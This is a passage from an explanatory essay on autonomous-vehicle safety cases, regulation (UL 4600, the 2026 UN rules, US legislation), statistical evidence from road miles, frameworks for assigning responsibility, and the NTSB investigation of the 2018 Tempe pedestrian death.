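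| The sensors detect a cyclist near a parked vehicle in time for the car to react | Track tests with a dummy cyclist, by day and by night | Sensors in the fleet are as clean and well aligned as on the track |
| The software allows for the chance that she will pull out | 30,000 simulated encounters without a collision | Simulated cyclists move as cyclists in this city do |
| If the software predicts her path wrongly, the car can still avoid her | Track tests in which the dummy moves out late | City roads offer as much grip and room as the track |
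| The company will notice if any of this stops being true | Automatic reports of close passes, which a named engineer reviews every week | The taxi firm passes on every report |

The argument is that the car hits a cyclist only if it fails to see her or misjudges her path, and then also fails to avoid her. Monitoring is there to catch whatever the tests missed. A weakness of this argument is that the two failures are not independent. A car that has misjudged a cyclist's path is already pulling alongside her, so it has less room than usual and a late manoeuvre is more likely to fail. If the software misjudges a path one time in 100 and a late manoeuvre usually fails one time in 100, collisions will therefore be more frequent than the one in 10,000 found by multiplying the two rates.

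The collision in the cyclist's case contradicts the second and third claims. It doesn't show which assumption was false, but it narrows the possibilities. If the simulated cyclists nearly always stayed by the kerb, the 30,000 encounters were mostly irrelevant to the hazard, and whoever accepted them as evidence should explain that decision. Instead of asking only "Why did you release this?", the cyclist can ask about a particular assumption. Some researchers draw diagrams that connect each assumption to the people responsible for it.

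A safety case also has to cover more than one organisation. HORIBA MIRA assumed a separate manufacturer and operator, as in the cyclist's case. The developer can test the sensors, but the taxi firm has to keep them clean. If the developer assumes the sensors will be clean but never tells the taxi firm, nobody has taken on the job of cleaning them.

### UL 4600 and the developers' own methods

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case and has long lists of topics, such as other road users, machine learning and maintenance. The developer must address each topic or explain why it does not apply, which makes it harder to overlook a hazard. The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate or a list of tests to pass.

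UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim. For example, the developer could claim that its taxis rarely pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, and set the threshold at one pass in 1,000. If the recorded rate is three in 1,000, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The people who made the claim then have to correct it or take the cars off the road.

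Assessors who are independent of the people who wrote the safety case must check it. Their role responsibility is to look for gaps in the argument, while the developer remains responsible for its claim. If an assessor approves a bad safety case, both the assessor and the developer have failed at their jobs.

Developers have published outlines of their own methods. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, released a framework in 2021 whose main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. The last claim is unusual because it is about the company rather than the vehicles. Even if a truck passed every test, Aurora would still have to show, for instance, that its staff can raise safety concerns.

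Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour in traffic or the running of the service. The cyclist's collision would fall under behaviour, since nothing on the taxi broke. Waymo says on its website that it judges readiness by the methods in its safety case and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. Aurora and Waymo each decide when their own case is good enough, and outsiders can read the outline of the argument but not most of the evidence.

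Independent review can also fail. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not checked their work properly. A developer whose vehicles have driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same assumption.

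### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, in two legal forms because countries approve cars in different ways. As Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

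Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation passed by consensus, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a vehicle-rules tracking site.

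Both versions require a manufacturer to submit a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and must have an audited safety management system. Sandhu and colleagues note that these duties also reach suppliers and software developers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafters relied more on these elements, and on monitoring in service, than on strict pass/fail tests. The page also mentions an annex listing the behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to consider them.

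After the cars go into service, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit performance data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. Each car must also store data about its driving. Sandhu and colleagues say these detailed logs are meant to help people determine responsibility after an incident.

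The rules also assume that a car's software will not learn on the road in a way that changes how it drives, and Sandhu and colleagues describe this as a prohibition. The part of Matthias's argument that depends on machines changing after their makers have tested them therefore does not apply to a car that complies. Such a car will also fail Floridi and Sanders's test of adaptability when judged by anyone who knows how it works. The drafters did not need a theory of agency to reach this rule, because a safety case covers a particular version, and its evidence would go out of date if the car kept changing how it drives.

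Who reviews the safety case depends on the country. Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews it, while under the Global Technical Regulation a designated assessor may do so, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Approval gives the cyclist somebody else to question. In Germany, for instance, she could ask the developer why it thought the tests were good enough, and the authority why it agreed. But each may blame the other. The developer may reply that an expert regulator accepted its argument, and the regulator may reply that it relied on the developer's data.

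Responsibility is even harder to assign when a supplier makes the driving system. In October 2026 British officials presented a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on approving a driving system as a unit separate from the car, including how such approvals divide responsibility. If one company sells its driving software to five carmakers, each with different brakes and sensors, no single company will have seen all the evidence unless the rules require someone to put it together.

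### What a competent and careful driver would have done

The UN regulation requires the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, quotes this requirement and proposes the same standard for Great Britain. The department considers this a higher standard than that of an average driver, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

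The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, considered three safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. An earlier government proposed the first, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some critics thought it was too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

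The cyclist's injury counts differently under the three standards. If a driver should have expected her to pull out round the van, the taxi fails the second standard by hitting her. It could still meet the third if its fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. The result under the first depends on whether that standard applies to each manoeuvre or to the fleet's overall record. The taxi fails on this manoeuvre, because a careful driver who sees a cyclist approaching a parked van hangs back. But careful drivers also make mistakes occasionally, so a fleet that made this mistake less often than they do would meet the standard on its overall record.

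The UN drafters have left this choice largely to manufacturers. A July 2026 draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept. They may compare their system with a model of a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or do both, and the draft does not presume that any approach is better. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

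Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US regulator that a hypothetical human driver is a sound general idea but needs objective criteria. Without them, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can tell whether a system complies. Flexibility is useful because a fixed list of manoeuvres would encourage developers to train for the list. But a developer that picks both the measure and the threshold can choose ones it already meets. The reviewer therefore has to judge the criterion as well as the evidence, and has to judge the criterion before seeing how well the taxis score.

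### Safety cases that stay with the manufacturer

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but the vote did not make it American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, and must explain why in writing if it decides it cannot. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

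The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a U.S. bill, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case. Representative Latta introduced it in the House on 5 February 2026, and it went to committee. The bill defines a safety case the way engineers do, as claims, supported by arguments and evidence, that the system will not present an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to describe the hardware, software and operational design domain, set out its hazard analyses and acceptance criteria, and explain how the system detects and responds to vulnerable road users, including cyclists.

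The bill directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue a detailed rule by 30 September 2027, requiring a safety case for each version of the system. In the cyclist's case, the developer could not have relied on last year's safety case after updating the system last week. But the manufacturer would have to submit a safety case only if the regulator asked for it, and the bill's safety-case provisions do not require an independent review first.

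In its comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its cars are safe enough for public roads. American regulation already works largely this way. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are in use. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA or independent experts to test the claims before deployment.

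Providing safety cases on request has some advantages. Developers update their software often, and a regulator that received a long document for every version might read none of them properly. A manufacturer that knows the regulator can demand the document at any time also has a reason to write it carefully. However, the regulator is most likely to ask after something has gone wrong. The safety case would then help investigators find out what the company had believed, but nobody outside the company could have noticed beforehand that its simulated cyclists always stayed by the kerb. A workable compromise would be to require independent review of every new safety case and of any update that changes how the car behaves around people, and to let the company keep the remaining paperwork until the regulator asks for it.

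### How many miles are enough

A developer might avoid arguments about simulation by pointing to its record on the road, but how far it would have to drive depends on how rare the harm is. If a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile and the crashes are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn).

To support the claim that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles, the developer needs so many miles without a death that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of managing it:

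e^(−n / 100,000,000) = 0.05

n = 100,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles

This is what supporting a claim with 95% confidence usually means. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. For the round figure of one death per 100 million miles, the requirement is 300 million miles with no deaths, about 474 million with one, and about 630 million with two.

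After n miles, or n tests, without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The taxi developer's acceptance criterion was one injury in 10 million miles, so the developer needs about 30 million miles without an injury. With 500 taxis each driving 150 miles a day, that would take 400 days, which is too long to wait before approving an update.

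The developer can gather this evidence faster in simulation. If a taxi meets a cyclist who is about to pull out once every 1,000 miles, one injury in 10 million miles means one in 10,000 encounters. The safety case uses 30,000 simulated encounters because that many without a collision are enough to support the claim. But if the cyclist actually pulled out in only 300 of them, the tests support only a collision rate below one in 100 when a cyclist pulls out. The fleet drives 75,000 miles a day and meets about 75 such cyclists, so the developer could not rule out nearly one collision a day. The total is 30,000 either way, so a reviewer has to check how many of the simulated cyclists pulled out.

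### Waymo's record and its changing software

Waymo has the most evidence from real roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of the 300 million-mile target. If there had been no deaths, the calculation would support a rate below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. However, Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries and relies mainly on outcomes that are common enough to count.

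Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of an expected 58. They had nine injury crashes with cyclists instead of an expected 65, which is 86% fewer. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The human figures leave out freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. To match police records, it counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so a cyclist who swerved to avoid a Waymo and fell would not appear. It also counts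 crashes regardless of fault. Of the roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were between vehicles travelling one behind the other, and in many of those the Waymo may have been the car in front.

The benchmark is also an average driver, not a competent and careful one. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than average may well be safer than careful drivers too, but the comparison alone does not show this, because there is no agreed crash rate for careful drivers.

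Koopman objects that the software kept changing over those miles. The total includes miles driven by versions that Waymo retired long ago, but the next passenger will ride with the latest one. Suppose an update tripled the rate of injury crashes with cyclists. Waymo has had nine such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the new version would be expected to have one in its first 10 million miles instead of a third of one. There would still be a 37% chance that it had none, in which case the crash figures would not reveal the increased danger.

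Despite this objection, the miles driven by earlier versions still have some value as evidence, because successive versions share much of their design and the same organisation tested and approved them all. A long run of safe releases is good evidence that the company's process for approving releases works. It is weaker evidence that the latest version is safe, and counts towards that only if the company followed the same process this time. If the taxi developer had a perfect record over 50 updates and its safety engineer approved the fifty-first without reading the cyclist tests, the record would provide very little evidence about the safety of the version that hit the cyclist. This is a good reason to audit safety management as well as software, as the UN rules require.

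### What a safety case leaves unsaid about blame

The developer's acceptance criterion was fewer than one injury of this kind in 10 million miles. Its 500 taxis drive about 27 million miles a year, so the company was prepared to see two or three cyclists injured this way every year. The main claim can therefore be true even though this cyclist's arm was broken. The company could truthfully tell her that its safety case was sound and that it had expected somebody to be hurt.

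That may be a good answer if the taxis replace drivers who would have injured more people. But she can reasonably reply that she never agreed to the criterion. Passengers choose to ride in the taxis and the company earns money from them, while cyclists only share the road. A fleet could also injure fewer people overall but more cyclists than before. Waymo's separate figures for cyclists and pedestrians make this possible to check, and a safety case should set separate criteria for them too. Testing cannot settle whether it is fair to accept two or three injuries a year, because that is an ethical question.

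A claim in a safety case can be false even if no one was careless, since thorough tests can miss a fault. A safety engineer who approves an update without reading the evidence is careless even if the software turns out to be excellent. Blame depends on what a person knew and could control, and a safety case usually records little about either. The engineer's signature shows who approved the release, but not whether his managers had already announced the launch date.

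In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, responded to the UN rules by calling on regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear. A safety case can help by showing who made which claim and on what evidence. Liability law determines who must pay for an injury. A safety case can also make blame less fair if people treat the last person to sign it as having admitted fault. If a company wants an engineer's signature to show real approval, it has to give the engineer the power to refuse to sign.

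## Methods that trace responsibility through a safety argument

An engineer's signature on a safety case doesn't show which checks that engineer was responsible for, or who should have done the others. A group of engineers, philosophers and lawyers, many of them at the University of York, has been developing methods to assign these responsibilities before an accident and trace them afterwards.

### What designers intend and what they can specify

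*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that the difficulty begins with the specification. A developer may intend its taxi to drive considerately around cyclists, but its engineers have to turn that into explicit requirements, such as a minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres. A car could keep that distance and still fail to allow for a cyclist who is about to pull out. The paper uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. The gap has three causes: city streets are too varied and changeable to describe completely, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and it makes decisions that people used to make by judgement.

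With machine learning, engineers can train software on examples instead of describing everything, but they then have to show that the software has learned what they intended. For example, the software might assign an 83% probability that a shape in a video frame is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might assign 26% to a human being and 67% to a road sign.

The same gap appears in medicine with AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 measurements and ignores their history. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the program may recommend more fluid even when any doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. The doctor makes the final decision, but a busy doctor may start to follow the advice automatically.

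Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap creates a gap in moral responsibility. If designers cannot fully state what they want a car to do, its behaviour does not fully represent their intentions and they cannot foresee all of it, which weakens both their control and their knowledge. Unlike much of Matthias's argument, this one applies to software that learns nothing after release, such as the taxi's. No employer can completely specify how a human driver should pass cyclists either, but the driver uses her own judgement where her instructions are incomplete, and she can answer for it. An incomplete specification therefore threatens responsibility only when whatever fills in the missing parts cannot answer for the result.

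As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues suggest that design teams use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and relevant facts, and revise any of these until they fit together. For example, engineers and lawyers might discuss whether a car should cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle. Crossing breaks the law, but stopping could lead to a rear-end collision. Simulation can supply more cases like this.

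In the cyclist's case, a team might have decided that the taxi should never overtake a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. Even if training had failed to produce that behaviour, the engineers could have tested the software against the decision, and the cyclist could have asked the team about it.

The semantic gap also contributes to a gap in legal liability. If an employee carelessly injures somebody, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the employee well. This rule does not apply when a machine does the job, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. Under the general English law that Burton and colleagues examine, the victim must then show that the firm using the machine was itself careless, or that the manufacturer was careless or sold a defective product. All of this is hard to prove when nobody fully specified what the machine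 should do. Driverless vehicles are an exception, because the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the vehicle's insurer liable, so victims can get compensation more easily. Elsewhere, Burton and colleagues worry that the gap will give companies a reason to replace employees with machines even where the machines are more dangerous.

Burton and colleagues propose a law that would treat the system as a person solely to make its user liable. If such a law covered the taxi, a court would ask whether a human who drove the same way would have been negligent. If so, the taxi firm would pay, even if it had run its fleet carefully. The system's personhood would be a legal fiction, and they reject full legal personhood for machines.

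They also want each safety case to show how moral and legal responsibility is divided among the manufacturer, operator and user. In 2019 they called their proposals for safety cases and regulation largely aspirational. The driving and sepsis examples illustrate the gaps but do not test the proposals.

### Who is responsible, for what, and in what way

To divide responsibility in a safety case, people have to say exactly what they are dividing. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, by Porter and colleagues, starts from the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and specifies each part. The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution, and can be responsible in a causal, role, legal or moral sense.

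There are seven kinds of occurrence. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions. Another three are the same things done by AI systems. Porter and colleagues mark these with a star, as in "decision*", to distinguish them from the first three. The last kind is a consequence, such as a collision.

Almost any accident has many causes, because a cause only has to be a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the accident. Porter and colleagues therefore add further conditions for responsibility. An actor is answerable for an occurrence, or has what they call moral attributability, only if the actor caused it with enough control and knowledge. To be open to blame, the actor must also have breached a moral duty or fallen short of the care that people generally owe one another. On their account, legal liability requires a legal duty as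 well as a causal contribution. Having a duty is never enough, so identifying whose job it was does not settle whether that person is to blame.

### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues apply the framework to a hypothetical collision. A crewless cargo vessel is sailing between two ports while an operator steers it from shore. The operator sees that the vessel will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the vessel switches to autonomous mode.

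It is raining hard, and nobody has maintained the cameras properly, so salt covers the lenses. The vessel's software can recognise obstacles when one of its sensors is impaired, but these images are too poor for it to use. It does not identify the other ship in time to avoid it. The crew of the other ship expect the vessel to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Their tracking equipment gives its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it isn't going to turn, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

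Porter and colleagues draw the causes as a diagram and then add roles, legal liability and moral responsibility in turn. The main results look like this:

| Occurrence | Actor | Role | Answerable for the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | Communications provider | Duty to maintain the service | Possibly, if it could have prevented the failure |
| No steering signal reaches the vessel | Remote operator | Duty to avoid collisions | No, because the operator could not send one |
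| Salt covers the cameras | Vessel's owner | Duty to maintain them | Probably, since the owner could have foreseen the danger |
| Somebody judges the software safe to install | Vessel's manufacturer | Duty to supply a safe vessel | Depends on whether it could have foreseen the failure |
| The software does not identify the ship* | AI system | Task of identifying obstacles | Never |

A plain list of causes would treat the operator's failure to steer and the owner's neglect of the cameras as the same sort of thing. Adding the conditions for moral responsibility clears the operator of blame for failing to steer, but it also leads Porter and colleagues to consider what else the operator could have done, such as warning the other ship. The original diagram did not include the lack of a warning. If the operator could have given one and had a duty to do so, the operator may still be to blame for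 that omission.

The diagram also separates the actors who pay from those who should explain themselves. The dead sailors' families might sue over the dirty cameras, because proving that somebody neglected a lens is much easier than tracing a neural network's failure to a particular company. Porter and colleagues assume that the families win a claim against the manufacturer. If everyone stopped at that result, they might never ask why the manufacturer thought the software could cope with bad images.

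The method does not settle disagreements about the conditions themselves. Two investigators who disagreed about whether the manufacturer could have foreseen such poor images would draw different diagrams, though they could see from the diagrams where they disagreed. Porter and colleagues also chose the facts of the collision, and they left out the regulators and most suppliers to keep the diagrams readable. The example shows that the method works on a simple case, but not that investigators could use it when hundreds of people had contributed and half the records were missing.

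### Checking roles before anything goes wrong

Safety engineers can also draw such a diagram in advance to look for weaknesses in how an organisation has divided the work. In *What's my role?*, a team from York adds resources, such as training data and software tools, to the actors and occurrences. Lines show who uses each resource and who reports to whom. Engineers then check whether each task could be missing, late, incorrect or only partly done, and whether it could conflict with somebody else's, belong to the wrong person or be too much for one person. The team adapted this list of prompts from methods for finding hazards in industrial plants.

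In the taxi developer's safety case, for instance, a named engineer is responsible for reviewing reports of close passes every week. If the fleet sends her 2,000 reports a week and each takes five minutes to review, she would need about 167 hours a week to review them all, so she could read only a small fraction. The claim that the company will notice a problem would then be weak, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing the report that mattered.

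The team used the method on a program it was developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a serious complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A doctor uses the program as a second opinion during a consultation. Using the prompts, the team found that somebody needed to check the quality of the software tools used to build the program. It also found that missing entries in the patient database could make predictions worse for some kinds of patient, so it gave the developer the task of checking the data.

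The most useful finding was that several of the proposed safeguards against wrong predictions were jobs for the doctor, such as discussing the result with the patient, examining the program's explanation and relying on clinical expertise if the two disagreed. Each was sensible, but together they could lengthen consultations and increase the risk the doctor bears. The team warns that the doctor could become a "liability sink", who absorbs the blame for faults that other people introduced. An engineer who checked only that every hazard had a safeguard might miss this combined effect.

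The team intends such models to support a safety case, which may later become evidence in court. Engineers who can show they did their own jobs diligently would have some protection against unfair blame. A clear record could also help a claimant show that a company had left an important job undone.

There is still little evidence that the models prevent harm. The team also modelled the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, but used the findings of an investigation that had already identified the failures. With the diabetes model, the team found gaps without such findings, and outside experts reviewed the work, but no later incident has tested whether these are the gaps that matter. Safety engineers still need a method. According to *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2025), regulators increasingly require them to show that they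 use AI responsibly, but the profession has no agreed way of doing so.

### Recording whom a design protects

Role models show who made a decision, but the decision may favour some people over others. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander want developers to state and defend such choices. They point out that British law requires a system's overall risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and that several designs can meet this requirement while distributing the risk differently. For example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer cyclists but makes the car brake more often for things that aren't there, which could cause more rear-end collisions.

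Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", each of which gives priority to a different kind of risk. A developer might concentrate on the most likely harms, the most severe ones, or those that affect a particular group, such as children. Two of the profiles are about fairness. In an invented example, eight cyclists and four passengers are injured in every million trips with human drivers, and a developer can prevent four of these twelve injuries. If it aims for an equal improvement, it prevents two injuries in each group, leaving six cyclists and two passengers hurt. If it aims for an equal outcome, it prevents four injuries to cyclists, leaving four people hurt in each group. The total is eight either way, so readers of a safety case that reported only the total couldn't tell which aim the developer had chosen.

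The choice goes into an argument with the same structure as a safety case. Its main claim is that the vehicle behaves, and will continue to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its surroundings. To support this, the developer has to show that:

- its engineers followed their professional code
- it has stated the ethical principles behind the car's behaviour, and they fit local law and social norms
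- it has turned those principles into a risk profile and then into design requirements
- the car meets the requirements
- it will find and deal with any conflict between the principles and behaviour that the car learns or shows later.

Menon and Alexander allow selfish principles as well as generous ones because they want the argument to record the real reasons for a design. A developer might admit that it concentrated on minor collisions to protect its reputation. Few companies would volunteer this in a document that could end up in court. A reviewer can check which risks a design reduces but cannot reliably check why the company chose it, so the risk profile is likely to be more useful than the stated motive.

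They also think people need this information to consent to the risk. Publishing the profile would let the cyclist object to it, but being able to read it would not amount to consent, because she has to use the same streets as the taxis either way. Menon and Alexander left a working case study for later.

### Whether anyone could reasonably object

The taxi developer's acceptance criterion allowed two or three injured cyclists a year, and no cyclist had agreed to it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) addresses this kind of complaint. Its main claim is that the use of a system is ethically acceptable, defined to mean that nobody the system affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The definition comes from the social-contract tradition, in particular the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It does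 not give everyone a veto, because only reasonable objections count.

The argument uses four principles familiar from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Transparency supports all four. A team lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each affected group, then compares the lists to see whether the overall distribution is fair. No group may bear only risks, and people who bear risks for very little benefit must receive more benefit or some compensation. The team also checks that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, the team meets the people affected, or representatives they trust, and together they use reflective equilibrium to agree on changes.

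Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless taxi service from a city's main railway station. Passengers gain convenience and the operator earns money, but human taxi drivers may lose their jobs, and pedestrians share the streets with the cars. The parties might accept the service if the operator protects people's privacy, the taxi drivers get retraining, and the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

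In the cyclist's case, the developer would have to justify its criterion by showing what cyclists gain, not just that the taxis make the average person safer. The gain is obvious if the taxis injure far fewer cyclists than human drivers did. But if the taxis protect passengers while injuring as many cyclists as before, cyclists could reasonably reject them unless they gained in some other way.

Most of the difficulty is in judging what "reasonably" requires. A cyclist and a taxi company could fill in the same lists and still disagree about whether a benefit is large enough. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful participants could dominate the discussion, so they recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, and ensuring that the most vulnerable groups are properly represented. They also admit that there is no agreed way to measure many of the harms and benefits.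 The finished document would record a judgement and its reasons, so people could at least challenge them.

Porter and colleagues deliberately leave responsibility out of the ethics case, so even a good one could leave the cyclist without an answer. They expect someone to write a separate argument about responsibility and connect it to the ethics case. Until then, a developer could show that its taxis distribute risk fairly without showing who would explain a collision.

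Kaas, Porter and Lim (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, applied the pattern to Dora, a telemedicine AI system that talks to patients. They reported in their interim findings that it helped them identify ethical problems and start working out how to distribute benefits and risks more fairly, although many challenges remained. These findings are evidence that people can use the pattern, but not that using it improves outcomes for patients. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader framework that considers safety, privacy and equity in a single argument.

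### Tasks without duties

In the York responsibility models, a machine can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot have duties, because Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot choose to act otherwise. Whenever a diagram contains a starred decision, action or omission, its users therefore have to keep looking for the people and institutions behind it. A company cannot end the inquiry by saying that its software made the decision, or pass its duties on to the software.

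Even with this assumption, the search may not find anyone responsible. Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless we allow that it can disappear, but their own conditions allow cases where nobody is responsible. Suppose the vessel's owner had cleaned the cameras, the operator had warned the other ship, and the manufacturer had tested the software as well as anyone could. The collision would still have causes, but perhaps nobody would be morally responsible for it. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap and Demirtas would call it bad luck. If users of the method insisted on finding a culprit anyway, they could blame someone unfairly, which its designers want to avoid.

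Floridi has little reason to object to the assumption. A starred action that leads to harm is close to what he means by an accountable machine, and he also leaves moral responsibility with people. He might want to label the AI system a "moral agent", but the lines in the diagram could stay the same.

List has a stronger objection. Porter and colleagues rule out duties for all machines, whereas he would test what each machine can do. He thinks a future machine that met his three conditions could have duties, but in their notation it would still have only tasks. They would reply that the machine still could not choose otherwise, so the two sides disagree about what counts as choosing.

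List could also question how Porter and colleagues treat companies. They count companies as moral agents, but only because they reduce a company's agency to that of its members, who can choose. List's voting paradox is a counterexample, since a panel of engineers can approve an update that every one of them thinks is unready. If a company can reach a decision that none of its members agrees with, its agency is not just the sum of theirs, and it is harder to rule out machines as moral agents simply because they have no human members. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their account of companies is a simplification, and each engineer could still explain their own vote.

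The taxi and the vessel make no moral judgements, so List would not give them duties either. The assumption is therefore reasonable for both. Anyone who used the notation for a machine that could weigh moral reasons would have to defend the assumption.

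## What incident investigations find and whom they name

In the best-documented crashes of self-driving cars, investigators have found people who could have prevented the harm. The most detailed investigation followed the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo hit and killed her at 39 miles per hour. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was testing its driving software in the car. Rafaela Vasquez, an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat.

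The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg.

### Six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
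|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | By turns nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
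| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The wrong labels kept it from predicting her path because, whenever the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, but Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. ATG's engineers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still have worked out her path from her movements, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

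The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before the impact, but 0.3 seconds later it found that it no longer could. By then, avoiding her would have required braking harder than ATG's limit of 0.71 g, although the car could have reached about 0.92 g on that road. In such an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, because ATG worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It did not warn Vasquez when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. So 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

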